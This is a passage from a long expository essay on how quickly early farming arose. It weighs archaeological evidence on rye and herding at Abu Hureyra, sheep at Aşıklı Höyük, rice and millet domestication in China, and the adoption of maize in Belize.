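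*New evidence of Late Glacial cereal cultivation at Abu Hureyra* (Hillman, Hedges and colleagues, 2001) argues that the villagers made up for the loss by planting. It dates systematic cultivation to at least 13,000 years ago, before the end of the Ice Age, with rye among the first crops. Hillman, who had also run the harvesting experiments on wild wheat, based this on weeds and plump grains.

Zeder (2011) recounts in *The Origins of Agriculture in the Near East* that direct dating traced most of the plump, domesticated-looking grains to the farmers' layers, above those of the foragers, and that only three grains of rye were 12,000 to 13,000 years old. Hillman accepted that wild rye occasionally produces grains this large, but he put the chance of finding one among gathered wild rye at practically nil. That seems too confident, given the plump wild-type barley from el-Hemmeh.

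The supposed field weeds became more common as the climate dried but, as at other early sites, many also grow in untilled wild stands. Sue Colledge, one of Hillman's co-authors in 2001, later re-examined the plant remains with James Conolly. In *Reassessing the evidence for the cultivation of wild crops* (2010), they agree that the drier climate made the best wild foods harder to get. They think people then ate a wider range of less attractive wild plants, and that this explains the change in the seeds more simply than cultivation does.

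The later history of rye also counts against Hillman's claim. Zeder notes that people along this stretch of the Euphrates used less and less rye as the climate warmed and then stopped altogether. Domesticated rye next appears more than 2,000 years later, in small amounts, in central Turkey. If the villagers had domesticated rye, it would probably have spread, or at least stayed in use. They may have sown it for a few seasons, but three grains are weak evidence for a crop.

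A more basic problem for both sides is that many of the seeds may not be remains of human food. The archaeobotanist Naomi Miller suggested in the 1990s that they came from gazelle dung burned as fuel, and so would show what gazelle ate. Hillman and the specialists on the animal bones replied that wood was plentiful, that gazelle could not have eaten some of the plants, and that the seeds ripened at the wrong time of year for the gazelle hunt. Smith and colleagues have since found burned dung in the foragers' hearths, from the phase when small steppe seeds became more common. Some of those seeds could therefore be animal feed, which would explain them without a new crop or a wider human diet.

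If Hillman was right, and later farming developed from this rye cultivation, the village took about 3,700 years to go from its first sowing to an economy of crops and herds. Without the rye evidence, nothing found at Abu Hureyra dates the start of cultivation. Moore thought people had domesticated einkorn nearby during the few centuries when the site was largely deserted, but counts of wheat ears from other sites make such a quick change unlikely.

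### From gazelle to sheep and goats

Gazelle herds migrated past Abu Hureyra every spring. Anthony Legge and Peter Rowley-Conwy studied the animal bones from the village and found both newborn and adult gazelles, which suggests that hunters killed whole migrating herds, perhaps by driving them into traps. *Gazelle Killing in Stone Age Syria* (Scientific American, 1987) notes that the hunting continued long after agriculture had begun.

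People at Abu Hureyra hunted a few wild sheep from the beginning, and the share of sheep among their prey gradually rose. Goats appeared suddenly in phase 2A, at first in larger numbers than sheep. The surrounding country is poor terrain for wild goats, so people probably brought them in. Legge and Rowley-Conwy concluded from the size of the bones that both animals were domesticated by this phase. The villagers therefore had herds for centuries while still getting more of their meat from gazelle, so the arrival of domesticated animals did not cause the switch to herding.

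According to Moore, the switch happened "quite suddenly right across the site". He dates it using evidence from four trenches, given here in uncalibrated radiocarbon years ago. In Trench B the change comes partway up the sequence, and charcoal from just below it dates to 8190 ± 77. The layers in Trench D are all from before the change, and their latest date is 8300 ± 150. The farmers' layers in Trenches E and G are almost entirely from after it, and their earliest dates are 8330 ± 100 and 8320 ± 80. Moore puts the switch at about 8,300 radiocarbon years ago, or roughly 9,300 calendar years ago.

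The samples from before the switch thus appear slightly younger than those from after it, but the dating errors are large enough to explain this. If the change had taken three centuries, the two groups of dates would probably have been clearly separate and in the right order. A change that took fifty or a hundred years would be very hard to tell from one that took five years.

The claim that the whole village switched from hunting to herding together is a little weak. Moore used the switch as his main marker for dividing phase 2A from 2B, and so for matching layers in trenches that did not touch. If layers are assigned to the later phase because they contain many sheep bones, they can't also show that every household changed at the same time. Radiocarbon dates are the only independent evidence, and they could miss a lag of several generations between one part of the village and another.

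Bone counts also measure each animal's share of the total, which can jump when only one animal becomes more or less common. Suppose the villagers ate 80 gazelle for every 20 sheep and goats, and the gazelle then fell to 10. The share of sheep and goats would rise from 20% to 67% even if the flocks had not grown. Overhunting or a change in the gazelle's migration route could have caused such a fall. The flocks probably did grow, though, because the village doubled in area in the phase after the switch and had more people to feed.

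Even if the switch from hunting to herding took only a decade, it was the last part of a much longer change. Moore describes "a series of swift adjustments" separated by long stable periods, in which foragers became farmers who hunted and then, some 1,300 years later, farmers who herded. Plant use changed on a different schedule from animal use, and people seem to have still gathered wild cereals when they had fields and flocks. One layer from after the switch held domesticated wheat along with wild rye and einkorn dated to about 9,100 years ago. The wild grains may be a few centuries older than the wheat, so some could have come up from a lower layer. Abbo and Gopher suspect that gathering wild cereals also explains the mixed wheat counts at other sites.

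The timing at Abu Hureyra also fits badly with a single regional turning point. In *Niche construction and theory of agricultural origins*, Weninger reanalyses published plant and animal remains and argues that thousands of years of slow domestication ended about 10,200 years ago in an abrupt switch to herding and agriculture. The people of Abu Hureyra kept hunting gazelle for 900 years after that. *The Emergence of Animal Management in the Southern Levant* describes a stepwise decline in that region, where gazelle's share of hoofed animals levelled off and then fell in each of two successive periods.

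### Dung outside the hut

The shape and size of bones are a poor guide to when herding began, because animals' bodies change slowly in captivity. Archaeologists can sometimes detect herding earlier from the ages at which animals died, since herders tend to kill young males and keep females for breeding. *Herded and hunted goat genomes from the dawn of domestication* (2021) reports that people in the Zagros Mountains of Iran were managing goats by about 8200 BC, about a thousand years before the goats' bodies changed detectably. Neither method would reveal a family that kept two or three wild sheep for a month.

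Dung might show whether people kept live animals at Abu Hureyra. The guts of grazing animals produce spherulites, balls of calcium carbonate 5 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across. They survive for thousands of years in soil that isn't acidic, and some of them darken at 500 to 700°C, so they can also show that someone burned the dung. Smith and colleagues looked for spherulites in the fine dust of 43 of the old Abu Hureyra samples. Because modern sheep and goats also wander over ancient mounds, the team first measured samples with visible modern contamination to learn what it looked like under the microscope. They rejected nine samples and kept 34.

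The earliest huts, from phase 1A, had very few spherulites. In phase 1B, between 12,800 and 12,300 years ago, spherulites appeared in a firepit, some of them darkened, and a concentration of them lay in a work area just outside a hut. A sample from directly above the work area had few, so they probably had not washed down from later layers. Over the same period the villagers ate less small game and slightly more sheep and wild cattle, a pattern that other researchers have linked with early herding elsewhere. Smith and colleagues conclude that foragers kept a few live animals, probably wild sheep, beside the hut to eat in the months without gazelle, and burned the dung on the fire.

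Spherulites don't identify the species, so the argument that the dung came from sheep is based on animal behaviour. Captive male gazelle become aggressive, and wild cattle would have been much harder to capture alive. Sheep are easier to manage because they live in stable groups with a ranking among the males. People could also have collected dung from the piles gazelle leave to mark their territory. Smith and colleagues think this unlikely, because wood was plentiful and people had little reason to carry dung home from a distance.

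The spherulites could also have come from butchery, since they form in the intestines. Hunters who gutted gazelle outside the hut would have left some on the ground and perhaps thrown some into the fire. The contrast between phases may also partly reflect where the samples were taken. The low counts for phase 1A are from general debris in the pit dwellings, while the high counts for 1B are from a firepit and an outdoor work area, where dung is more likely to end up. The darkened spherulites are good evidence that foragers burned dung, but the evidence that they kept the animals that produced it is weaker, because it depends on very few samples and a small shift in the bones. No trace of a pen survives, though a few tethered sheep would not have needed one.

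Later levels complicate the use of dung as a measure of herding. Spherulites became more common as the farmers' flocks grew, and the farmers mixed dung into their plaster floors. But the amount of spherulites in the hearths fell by several orders of magnitude in phase 2B, when sheep and goats had overtaken gazelle. Smith and colleagues suggest that the flocks had become too big to keep in the village. This makes sense, but then both a rise and a fall in dung can count as signs of more herding. Chemical traces of faeces could help, because they differ between species. Dudgeon (2022), in *Archival approaches to environment and lifeways*, used such traces to confirm that the Neolithic villagers burned dung. A similar test on the foragers' firepit could show whether sheep were there.

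If the interpretation is right, people at Abu Hureyra kept live animals at least 3,000 years before herding overtook hunting. This was not necessarily the start of domestication. If people ate captured lambs before the lambs could breed, keeping them would not have changed later generations of sheep, just as reaping wild plants without resowing them leaves the plants unchanged. The practice might have taught people how to handle sheep, or it might have died out and begun again elsewhere.

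### A thousand years of sheep at Aşıklı Höyük

The mound of Aşıklı Höyük in central Turkey, occupied from about 8450 to 7450 BC, has a much finer record of how keeping captured animals could turn into herding. *An endemic pathway to sheep and goat domestication at Aşikli Hoyuk* (Stiner, Munro and colleagues, 2022) uses the ages and sexes of the dead animals to distinguish three successive systems. At first the villagers lived mainly by hunting and gathering, but they also caught wild lambs and kids in the surrounding hills and raised them for several months before killing them. Later some of the animals bred in the village, though people still brought in wild young. Finally the villagers kept large breeding herds, mainly for the meat of adult animals, unlike most later Neolithic herders.

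The animals seem to have been local. *The Population History of Domestic Sheep Revealed by Paleogenomes* reports ancient DNA evidence that people domesticated the wild sheep of central Turkey, which makes it less likely that Aşıklı received herds already domesticated elsewhere.

Sheep and goats rose from about 26% of the animal remains in the lowest level to as much as 92% near the top. In *Urine salts elucidate Early Neolithic animal management at Aşıklı Höyük, Turkey*, Abell, Quade and colleagues (2019) tracked the growth of the herds another way. They measured sodium, chlorine and nitrate in the Aşıklı Höyük mound and subtracted what soil, wood ash and rain would have supplied. They attribute the rest mostly to urine, partly because the nitrate is rich in nitrogen-15, as it is under modern feedlots. From the chlorine and nitrate, they estimated that between 0.01 and 0.025 people and animals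 lived on each square metre in the second-oldest level, and between 0.05 and 0.10 in the next, which begins about 10,000 years ago.

Lead researcher Jordan Abell said in Popular Archaeology's *Neolithic site reveals transition from hunting and gathering to animal herding* that this sharp change might be evidence of a more rapid transition. However, each estimate is an average over a whole level, and the middles of the two levels are roughly 250 years apart. A population that doubled every 110 years would have grown about fivefold in that time without any jump. The method also can't distinguish human urine from animal urine, so people may account for some of the increase.

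The bones and buildings fit a slower change better. Stiner, Özbaşaran and Duru (2021) write in *Aşıklı Höyük* that "gradual change was the rule", although its effects added up to a completely different village. Their mound preserves the stages in between, which gives them an advantage over Moore. If only the bottom and top levels of Aşıklı had survived, an excavator would have found a community of foragers with a few captive lambs directly under a farming village whose animal bones came almost entirely from sheep and goats.

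## Rice and millet in China

Rice in the Yangtze valley lost the tendency to shatter about as slowly as barley did in the Fertile Crescent. The two cases are a fairly independent test of how fast cereals change, because people in China started with different plants and had no known contact with farmers in the west. Further north, where the main crop was millet, people's diets seem to have changed much faster than the plants did.

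### Three centuries at Tianluoshan

Tianluoshan is a waterlogged village site in the Lower Yangtze region, near the coast south of Shanghai. Like wild wheat, wild rice sheds its ripe grain, so archaeologists can count the scars on its spikelets in the same way. Fuller, Qin and colleagues (2009), in *The Domestication Process and Domestication Rate in Rice*, found that the share of non-shattering rice rose from 27% to 39% between 6,900 and 6,600 years ago. They examined 2,641 spikelet bases, among more than 35,000 plant fragments, according to Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *When and where was rice domesticated* (2009). Acorns and water chestnuts dominated the earliest layers. Rice increased from 8% to 24% of all plant remains over the three centuries, and rice-field weeds also became more common.

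A rise in the share of non-shattering rice from 27% to 39% in 300 years implies a selection coefficient of about 0.002. At that rate, the share would take about 5,000 years to go from 1% to 99%.

The evidence from Southwest Asia comes mostly from comparing villages that may have had little connection to each other. At Tianluoshan the slow trend comes from a single village, so it can't be an average of many quick local switches at different dates. Abbo and Gopher's objection to the wheat counts could still apply, since the villagers might have grown fully domesticated rice while also gathering wild rice. But if they had been replacing wild rice with a fully domesticated crop, the wild rice should have declined. Assuming the spikelet bases are typical of all the rice at the site, rice that was not of the domesticated type rose from about 6% of the plant remains to about 15%. If the crop was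 already fully domesticated, the villagers would have had to gather more wild rice while also expanding their fields, which is possible but seems less likely than that the crop was still changing.

Unripe grain is a bigger difficulty, because a green spikelet tears off much as a domesticated one does, and people who want to lose as little rice as possible cut it early. Fuller, Qin and colleagues therefore put immature spikelets in a third category. Current World Archaeology's *Domestication of rice* reports that wild spikelets outnumbered domesticated ones in 4900 BC and that the reverse was true by 4600 BC. Only 39% of the later spikelets were domesticated and even fewer were wild, so more than a fifth were immature.

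Zheng, Crawford and colleagues (2016), in *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice*, classify the scars differently and conclude that non-shattering rice was already dominant by 7,000 years ago. By their count, the shattering share fell from 61% at Huxi to 58% at the later site of Kuahuqiao and 49% at Tianluoshan, which is about 2,000 years younger than Huxi. Their method makes the Tianluoshan rice look more domesticated, but it also makes the change up to that point look even slower.

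### The longer rice sequence

Allaby and colleagues had a few hundred fragments of each type of wheat but 30,912 spikelet bases for rice, including some from later sites in northern China. The Lower Yangtze sites also lie within about 65,000 square kilometres, compared with 3.5 million for the Fertile Crescent, so it is more plausible that one village's rice descended from another's.

Non-shattering forms made up less than 15% of the rice around 5700 BC and 46.7% a millennium later. Allaby and colleagues leave out immature spikelets, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the 27% and 39% from Tianluoshan. They estimate that the selection coefficient was around 0.001 before 5500 BC and peaked at about 0.0033 around 4750 BC. Selection then weakened as the process ended between 4000 and 3500 BC. Even if selection had stayed at its peak, non-shattering forms would have taken about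 2,800 years to rise from 1% to 99%.

Some later sites have a smaller share of non-shattering rice than earlier ones. Farmers may have carried rice north while it was still a mixture, so that the northern villages started with less domesticated stock. Allaby and colleagues think this explains some of the pattern, but that real declines in non-shattering rice, such as the one in the later layers at Maoshan in the Lower Yangtze, explain more of it. The spread of irrigation gave wild and weedy rice more places to grow. Weedy rice drops its seed in the paddy and comes up among the next year's crop, so farmers could have harvested more shattering rice even as they improved their fields.

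Nearby sites could also differ greatly. *Multiple indicators of rice remains and the process of rice domestication* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports non-shattering shares of 36% at Tianluoshan and 97% at Majiabang for the period from 6,500 to 5,800 years ago. If Majiabang's rice descended from the rice grown at Tianluoshan a few centuries earlier, the selection coefficient must have been roughly 0.007 to 0.013, two to four times Allaby and colleagues' peak. Majiabang's farmers may instead have started earlier or kept their fields further from wild rice. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the 0.046 needed for non-shattering rice to take over in 200 years.

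Ma and colleagues think domestication sped up after about 6,500 years ago, when small paddy fields became common and separated the crop from its wild relatives. By their figures, the non-shattering share rose by about 20 percentage points in the first 2,000 years and by 57 points in the next 1,500. Part of this acceleration would have happened without any change in farming, because under constant selection a new form spreads slowly in percentage points while it is rare and fastest when it makes up about half the crop. The same figures imply that the selection coefficient rose from about 0.0007 to 0.0018, a factor of about two and a half, while the rate of gain in percentage points rose by a factor of nearly four.

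### Phytoliths from Shangshan

The earliest villages of the Lower Yangtze belong to the Shangshan culture, which began about 10,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. Grain rarely survives there, so researchers use phytoliths, particles of silica that form inside plant cells and remain in the soil after the plant rots. Fan-shaped phytoliths form in the cells that make a rice leaf roll up, and they have a row of scale-like facets along the edge. *Bulliform Phytolith Research in Wild and Domesticated Rice Paddy Soil* reports that about 64% of these phytoliths have nine or more facets in soil from modern domesticated rice, compared with about 17% in soil from wild rice.

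In 2017, researchers directly dated phytoliths from Shangshan and found that the oldest were about 9,400 years old. The share with many scales rose over time. The team's leader, Lyu Houyuan, expressed "high confidence it is not wild rice" in Smithsonian Magazine's *Domestic Rice Was Grown in China 9,400 Years Ago*. But Archaeology Magazine's *10,000-Year-Old Rice Discovered in China* (2017) reported that poor preservation left it unclear whether the earliest phytoliths came from wild, domesticated or transitional plants.

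In a 2024 paper in *Science*, a team led by Lyu extended the sequence back into the Ice Age. They dated sediment layers by radiocarbon and by luminescence, which measures how long ago mineral grains were last exposed to light. Science and Technology Daily's *Decoding Evolution History of Rice* (2024) reports that they found wild rice had grown in the area for at least 100,000 years. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, people began gathering it about 24,000 years ago and cultivating it about 13,000 years ago. By about 11,000 years ago, the share of domesticated-type phytoliths had risen quickly to the level the team treats as domestication.

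The presence of rice is the most certain of these findings. The dates for gathering and cultivation are much less certain, because a phytolith from a leaf can't show that anyone ate the grain or sowed it. The number of scales also depends on water. Wild rice usually stands in water all year, so its leaves seldom roll and form fewer scales than those of rice in drained paddies, which roll more often. Ma and colleagues, including Lyu, collected figures that suggest how much water can affect the count.

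| Culture or period | Years ago | Phytoliths with nine or more scales | Non-shattering spikelet bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shangshan | 10,000–8,400 | 35% (early) | 9% (Huxi, late) |
| Kuahuqiao | 8,000–7,000 | 58% | 21% |
| Early Hemudu | 7,000–6,500 | 34% | 28% |
| Middle Hemudu and late Majiabang | 6,500–5,800 | 52% | 36% and 97% |
| Songze | 5,800–5,300 | 69% (early) | 96% |
| Late Liangzhu | 4,600–4,300 | 74% | 75–89% (with middle Liangzhu) |

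Between the Kuahuqiao and early Hemudu cultures, the phytolith share fell by 24 points while the spikelet bases became less wild. Wetter fields could explain the fall. If so, drier ground at the end of the Ice Age could have raised the share in rice that nobody had planted. Ma and colleagues still consider the phytolith share reliable enough to use alone, but *Bulliform Phytolith Size of Rice and Its Correlation With Hydrothermal Environment*, a study of rice species in southern China, states that scale counts are inconclusive as a sign of domestication and that their genetic basis is unclear.

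The spikelet bases from Huxi are probably the best check on the claim that people had domesticated rice by 11,000 years ago. Zheng and colleagues found 126 there, dating from 9,000 to 8,400 years ago, of which 77 were wild, 38 were intermediate and 11 were non-shattering. The sample is small, but so few non-shattering bases make it unlikely that most rice had stopped shattering 2,000 years earlier. It is also unclear whether rice was the main food. *Barnyard grasses were processed with rice around 10000 years ago* reports that residues on stone tools from Shangshan came largely from barnyard grass, a wild relative of some Asian millets, with smaller amounts of acorn and water chestnut.

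Allaby and colleagues' calculation puts the first selection for non-shattering rice at about 13,000 years ago, which would suggest cultivation by then, but the date depends heavily on the assumed strength of selection. If the strength of early selection had been 0.001, the figure they give for the period before 5500 BC, the same extrapolation would put the start at about 17,000 years ago.

### Millets, dogs and pigs

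Early farmers in northern China grew two millets, broomcorn and foxtail. The spikelet bases of millet almost never survive, so nobody can measure how quickly millet stopped shattering. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) instead uses evidence from grain size, tools, animal bones and diet to date domestication to between 8300 and 4300 BC.

The early date depends on Donghulin, a site in the hills west of Beijing, where excavators found 14 charred grains of foxtail millet and one of broomcorn. Nobody has dated the grains themselves, and their age of roughly 10,000 years comes from other seeds in the same deposit. Small seeds can move far through the soil, as the rye from Abu Hureyra shows. Some of the foxtail grains have a domesticated shape, but Stevens and colleagues say it is unknown whether they mark the start of continuous cultivation. Broomcorn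 grains began to change in size and shape around 6000 BC. If lasting cultivation began shortly before then, domestication took about 2,000 years, roughly half as long as the full range of dates suggests.

The main evidence for the later date is harvesting knives of stone and pottery, which appeared around 4600 to 4300 BC and became much more common after 4000 BC. A knife could favour plants that keep their seed, as a sickle does, but people can also use knives on plants that shed it. Stevens and colleagues present this link as tentative.

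Researchers argue that millet kept becoming more productive throughout domestication and long after it. Foxtail millet started as a poorer crop than broomcorn millet, with a small seed head and tiny grains. Domestication raised its yield by an estimated 1,180%, compared with 546% for broomcorn and 366% for rice. The millet figures are rough because the researchers used values from rice where they had no measurements for millet. Foxtail seems to have overtaken broomcorn between about 4300 and 3700 BC, when farmers in central China switched to it. About half of the growth in grain width came after 4000 BC, by which time the plants had probably already stopped dropping their seeds once ripe.

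Pigs in the Yellow River valley became smaller between about 6500 and 5500 BC, which suggests that people were already managing them. But the carbon in their bones indicates that most pigs still lived on wild food before 5400 BC, and that a diet heavy in millet became normal only after about 4500 BC. The data have a gap between those dates, so the switch may have been quicker than the dates suggest. Dogs came to depend on millet sooner than pigs did. About half of the sampled dogs from two early villages had eaten a lot of it, as had all of those sampled from about a thousand years later.

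Pigs and dogs could live on leftovers around permanent houses, and pigs turned some of the millet into meat. Each increase in yield made it easier for people to stay in one place and harder to go back to foraging. Stevens and colleagues suggest that some communities gave up cultivation in the early stages, perhaps including those of the Dadiwan culture in the west. After 4000 BC millet was a large part of the diet in most places, and giving it up would have been much harder.

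Millet also encouraged farmers to spread out. Stevens and colleagues estimate that a village of 50 people needed 30 to 36 hectares for millet, including fallow land, but only about 8 hectares for rice grown in wet fields. As its population grew, a millet village would therefore run short of nearby land sooner than a rice village.

### Who took up millet?

If incoming farmers had brought millet to the area around Donghulin, its appearance there would be little guide to how long the change to farming took elsewhere. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*, tested whether farmers had moved in, using DNA from seven people who lived between about 11,000 and 7,300 years ago. Three came from Donghulin and two each from Dengcaogouliang and Sitai, early farming sites to the north-west.

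Yang and colleagues compared how many genetic variants people at these sites shared with other ancient groups. If the farmers of Dengcaogouliang had descended partly from newcomers, they should have shared more variants with the newcomers' relatives than the people of Donghulin did. The team found no significant difference for any group tested, and concluded that the local lineage continued for more than 3,000 years. People at Sitai had 70 to 80% local ancestry, and the rest was related to hunter-gatherers from Mongolia and the region around Lake Baikal. Those foragers are unlikely to have brought millet farming.

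The sample from Dengcaogouliang is only two people, and migrants from a closely related group nearby would be very hard to detect. Local people could also have obtained seed from neighbours without mixing with them. The study includes no genomes from before people in the area began using millet, so it can't show whether the first millet eaters descended from earlier foragers there. However, the DNA makes it unlikely that newcomers largely replaced the local population between the time of Donghulin and that of the later farming villages.

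Another team, Ganyu Zhang and colleagues, instead assigns the oldest person from Donghulin, who lived about 11,000 years ago, to a deep lineage not seen before, according to thetimes.gr's *Ancient DNA reveals unknown human lineage in China*. Yang and colleagues, who studied the same skeleton, attribute the disagreement to the quality of the DNA data. If Zhang's team is right, the population at Donghulin may have changed before about 9,200 years ago, when the youngest of the three sampled people lived. That would weaken the case that the first people to use millet there were the farmers' ancestors, but it would not affect the continuity after that date.

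Further south, *A 6000-year genomic transect in the middle Yellow River* traces the main ancestry of later inhabitants to people who lived there 6,200 years ago. Farming was already well established by then, so these genomes can't show who started it.

### How quickly diets changed

Bones from the northern sites suggest that diets changed fairly fast. Eating millet raises the carbon-13 measurement in bone, which is about −20 per mil in people or animals living on wild food. Yang and colleagues report values of about −20 to −19 at Donghulin, which they interpret as moderate use of millet or similar plants. But these values are also close to those of the Chinese dogs that Stevens and colleagues think ate mostly wild food. A person from Yumin, a site about 8,400 years old, had a similar value. Fifteen people from Sitai and Dengcaogouliang, who lived between about 7,900 and 7,300 years ago, had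 values from −13.9 to −11.3, which indicate that they ate a great deal of millet.

The people of Yumin and Sitai were so alike genetically that Yang and colleagues treat them as sister groups. Their diet therefore seems to have changed within about 1,100 years at most, and perhaps 500 or less. However, the evidence for the older diet comes from only one person, and some wild plants in the region leave the same carbon trace as millet. At Xinglong, in the same province as Sitai, gathered plants, including some that leave this trace, often outnumber the millet. If most of the carbon did come from millet, people were relying on it at least 1,000 years before the date by which Stevens and colleagues think it had stopped shattering.

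A few northern villages relied heavily on millet before farming spread across northern China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Climate Study Reframes Origins of Millet Farming* (2026) reports that millet farming emerged about 8,000 years ago, remained limited for nearly 2,000 years, and then expanded rapidly around 6,000 years ago. It attributes the delay to cooler soils in the north-east, where early farming was concentrated. But its temperature record comes from a single deposit on the Loess Plateau, far to the south-west, and its estimates of where millet could grow come from simulations. The improvement in foxtail millet came at about the same time as the expansion and could also have contributed to it.

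At Tianluoshan too, diet seems to have changed faster than the crop. Rice's share of the plant remains tripled in 300 years, while the non-shattering share of the rice grew by less than 50%. Counts of charred and waterlogged remains are a poor measure of calories, since one acorn contains far more food than a grain of rice. But if the counts are taken at face value, rice's share rose by an average of a little over one percentage point per generation, and most of the plant remains still came from other species at the end of that period.

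## Maize in Mexico and Central America

People in south-western Mexico had begun to domesticate maize by about 9,000 years ago, but the first people in Central America known to have lived mainly on it did so about 4,000 years ago. Once the shift in diet began, it was fairly quick. In Belize, maize went from a minor food to most of the diet in about 700 years. In northern China, by contrast, some villages seem to have relied on millet while domestication was still changing the plant.

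### Two dozen kernels to a cob

Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass of the Balsas River valley. A teosinte ear has at most about a dozen seeds, each in a hard case, and it falls apart when ripe, as wild wheat does. The oldest traces of maize from the valley are starch grains and phytoliths from roughly 9,000 to 8,500 years ago. Kennett, Lipson and colleagues (2022), in *South-to-north migration preceded the advent of intensive farming in the Maya region*, cite these remains and genetic work as evidence that domestication began about 9,000 years ago. Another genetic estimate is that maize and teosinte diverged as early as 12,000 years ago. Neff, Busquets-Vass and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional adaptations to early maize cultivation*, think this date reflects divisions among wild populations, a problem that also affects the very early genetic dates for barley.

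Microscopic remains can show that people used maize, but not how much of it they ate. *Analysis of starch grains trapped in human dental calculus in Áspero, Peru* reports that maize starch was as widespread as starch from sweet potato and squash in the hardened plaque on teeth roughly 5,000 to 4,000 years old. Earlier isotope work, however, suggested that maize supplied less than 12% of calories in Áspero's valley. The starch from Mexico's Balsas valley is therefore good evidence that people grew maize there, but it doesn't show that maize was a staple.

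Some of the oldest known cobs come from dry caves in the Mexican highlands, such as Guilá Naquitz in Oaxaca and several in the Tehuacán Valley. The earliest from Tehuacán are about 5,400 years old, according to *Multi-isotope analysis of mammal bones* (Somerville, Casar and colleagues, 2026). Kennett and colleagues report that maize reached South America even earlier, more than 7,500 years ago, when it was still only partly domesticated.

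Neff and colleagues estimate that a cob from 5,000 to 6,000 years ago had only about 24 kernels. They calculate that 875 to 1,300 such cobs would have yielded 2.1 to 3.2 kilograms of dry maize, or about 2.4 grams (6 calories) per cob. Someone who got 30% of a 2,000-calorie diet from maize would have needed nearly a hundred cobs a day, and people had to grow, pick, shell and grind them. Maize is also low in lysine, an amino acid people must get from food, so even a large harvest could not replace meat or other protein-rich plants.

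Larger cobs had appeared by about 4,400 years ago at El Gigante, a rock shelter in Honduras. *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use from El Gigante* describes cobs of that age with 10 to 14 rows of kernels, similar in size to much later ones, and concludes that the plants were productive enough to be a staple. But very few cobs from the shelter are this old, and most of its 10,000 or more pieces of maize date from after 2,300 years ago.

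Kennett and colleagues suggest that farmers in South America improved maize and that the better varieties then came back north. Ancient DNA shows South American ancestry in cobs from El Gigante, but those cobs are only about 2,300 to 1,800 years old, so they can't show whether South American maize arrived in time to contribute to the change in diet two thousand years earlier.

### What people in Belize ate

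Heat and damp destroy most old bones in the tropics, but two dry rock shelters in the Maya Mountains of southern Belize, Mayahak Cab Pek and Saki Tzul, preserved burials from much of the past 10,000 years. A team led by the anthropologist Douglas Kennett used carbon and nitrogen isotopes to work out what the people buried there had eaten. *Early isotopic evidence for maize as a staple grain in the Americas* (2020) draws on 52 directly dated skeletons.

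Southern Belize suits the method well because almost no other food plant there has the same carbon signature as maize. Maize has a carbon-13 value of about −12 to −9 per mil relative to a laboratory standard, while most native plants fall between −34 and −23. Amaranth is an exception, but only traces of it appear in pollen samples from the region.

The people who died before about 4,700 years ago showed no clear sign of eating maize. Between 4,700 and 4,000 years ago, maize made up about 30% of some people's diets. After 4,000 years ago, it made up more than 70%. The University of Exeter's *"Unparalleled" discovery of ancient skeletons* (2020) adds that two nursing infants from the middle period had the isotopic signature of maize, which they must have got from their mothers' milk.

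If the average share rose from almost nothing to 70% in 700 years, it gained about 2.5 percentage points per generation, roughly twice as fast as rice increased among the plant remains at Tianluoshan. This average rate may understate how fast individual families changed. Nine people in Neff and colleagues' later study who lived between 4,700 and 3,000 years ago had carbon values ranging from −21, typical of a diet with little or no maize, to −13, which indicates a great deal. Households or communities switching quickly at different times would produce such a spread, but so could a few people each changing slowly from different starting points.

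The move to a maize staple seems to have happened within a population that had lived in the area for at least 900 years. Kennett and colleagues obtained DNA from twenty people buried in the two shelters and found that ancestry had changed sharply by about 5,600 years ago. Roughly 69% of the later people's ancestry came from a southern population related to present-day speakers of the Chibchan languages of southern Central America and Colombia. The rest came from the area's earlier inhabitants. The migrants may have carried maize, since forest clearing and small-scale cultivation increased at about the same time. But the people who died between 5,600 and 3,700 years ago were genetically similar, which suggests that the maize-heavy diet did not arrive with a later migration.

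Archaeologists have found no burials in the shelters from between 6,800 and 5,700 years ago. Maize probably reached the Maya lowlands during this gap, about 6,500 years ago, so the bones can't show whether people tried living on the new crop soon after it arrived and then gave it up.

### Was maize already in the food chain?

Neff and colleagues re-examined the early diet using the remains of 39 people from the two shelters and two later Maya towns. Earlier studies had measured the carbon in bone protein as a whole, but Neff's team measured it separately in five amino acids. The body can't make these amino acids, so it takes them from food, with their carbon almost unchanged.

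The 18 people who died between 6,100 and 3,000 years ago got an average of 23% of their protein from maize or from animals that had eaten it. Individual estimates ranged from 11% to 54%. The 21 people who died within the last 3,000 years averaged 80%, and no estimate was below 61%. These figures are shares of protein, and maize contains little protein, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of the whole diet in the 2020 study.

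Even the earliest person, who lived about 6,100 years ago, had some carbon from maize. Neff and colleagues think it came mostly from meat. They calculate that to get the observed lysine directly from maize, one person from about 5,070 years ago would have had to eat some 3.4 kilograms of fresh kernels a day, nearly twice an adult's normal intake of all food. A small daily portion of meat from turkeys or other animals that ate maize could have supplied the same amount. They conclude that people were regularly eating such animals 2,000 years before relying on maize themselves, and perhaps feeding them deliberately.

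This calculation assumes that lysine makes up 0.15% of the protein in maize, far below the 2 to 3% given in standard food tables. With the usual figure, the same person would have needed only a little over 100 grams of dry maize a day, which is realistic. Even if the lysine did come from meat, people could have hunted the deer and rodents that raided their plots, as some Maya farmers still do. The oldest direct evidence of domesticated animals in the region is only about 2,200 years old.

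The early estimates may also be slightly too high. The sample starts 6,100 years ago, after maize had reached Belize, so it can't show what the method would estimate for a diet without maize. An estimate of 11% could partly be model error. Still, in *Tracking Early and Middle Holocene Human Diet and Mobility in the Maya Lowlands*, Prufer likewise describes maize as a "minor, but notable" food before 4,700 years ago. People probably ate some maize by then, and this does not change when maize became a staple.

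The end of the rise is less certain than its start. Only four of the 39 people lived between 4,300 and 3,000 years ago, so the rise could have taken as long as 1,700 years based on the new measurements alone. Neff and colleagues still keep the 2020 end date of 4,000 years ago.

### How long was the delay?

The length of the delay depends on which plant and place one chooses.

| Interval | From (years ago) | To (years ago) | Length in years |
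|---|---|---|---|
| Domesticated squash in Oaxaca to farming villages in Mexico | 10,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Maize domestication in Mexico to substantial maize eating in Belize | 9,000 | 4,700 | 4,300 |
| Maize reaching the Maya lowlands to substantial maize eating in Belize | 6,500 | 4,700 | 1,800 |
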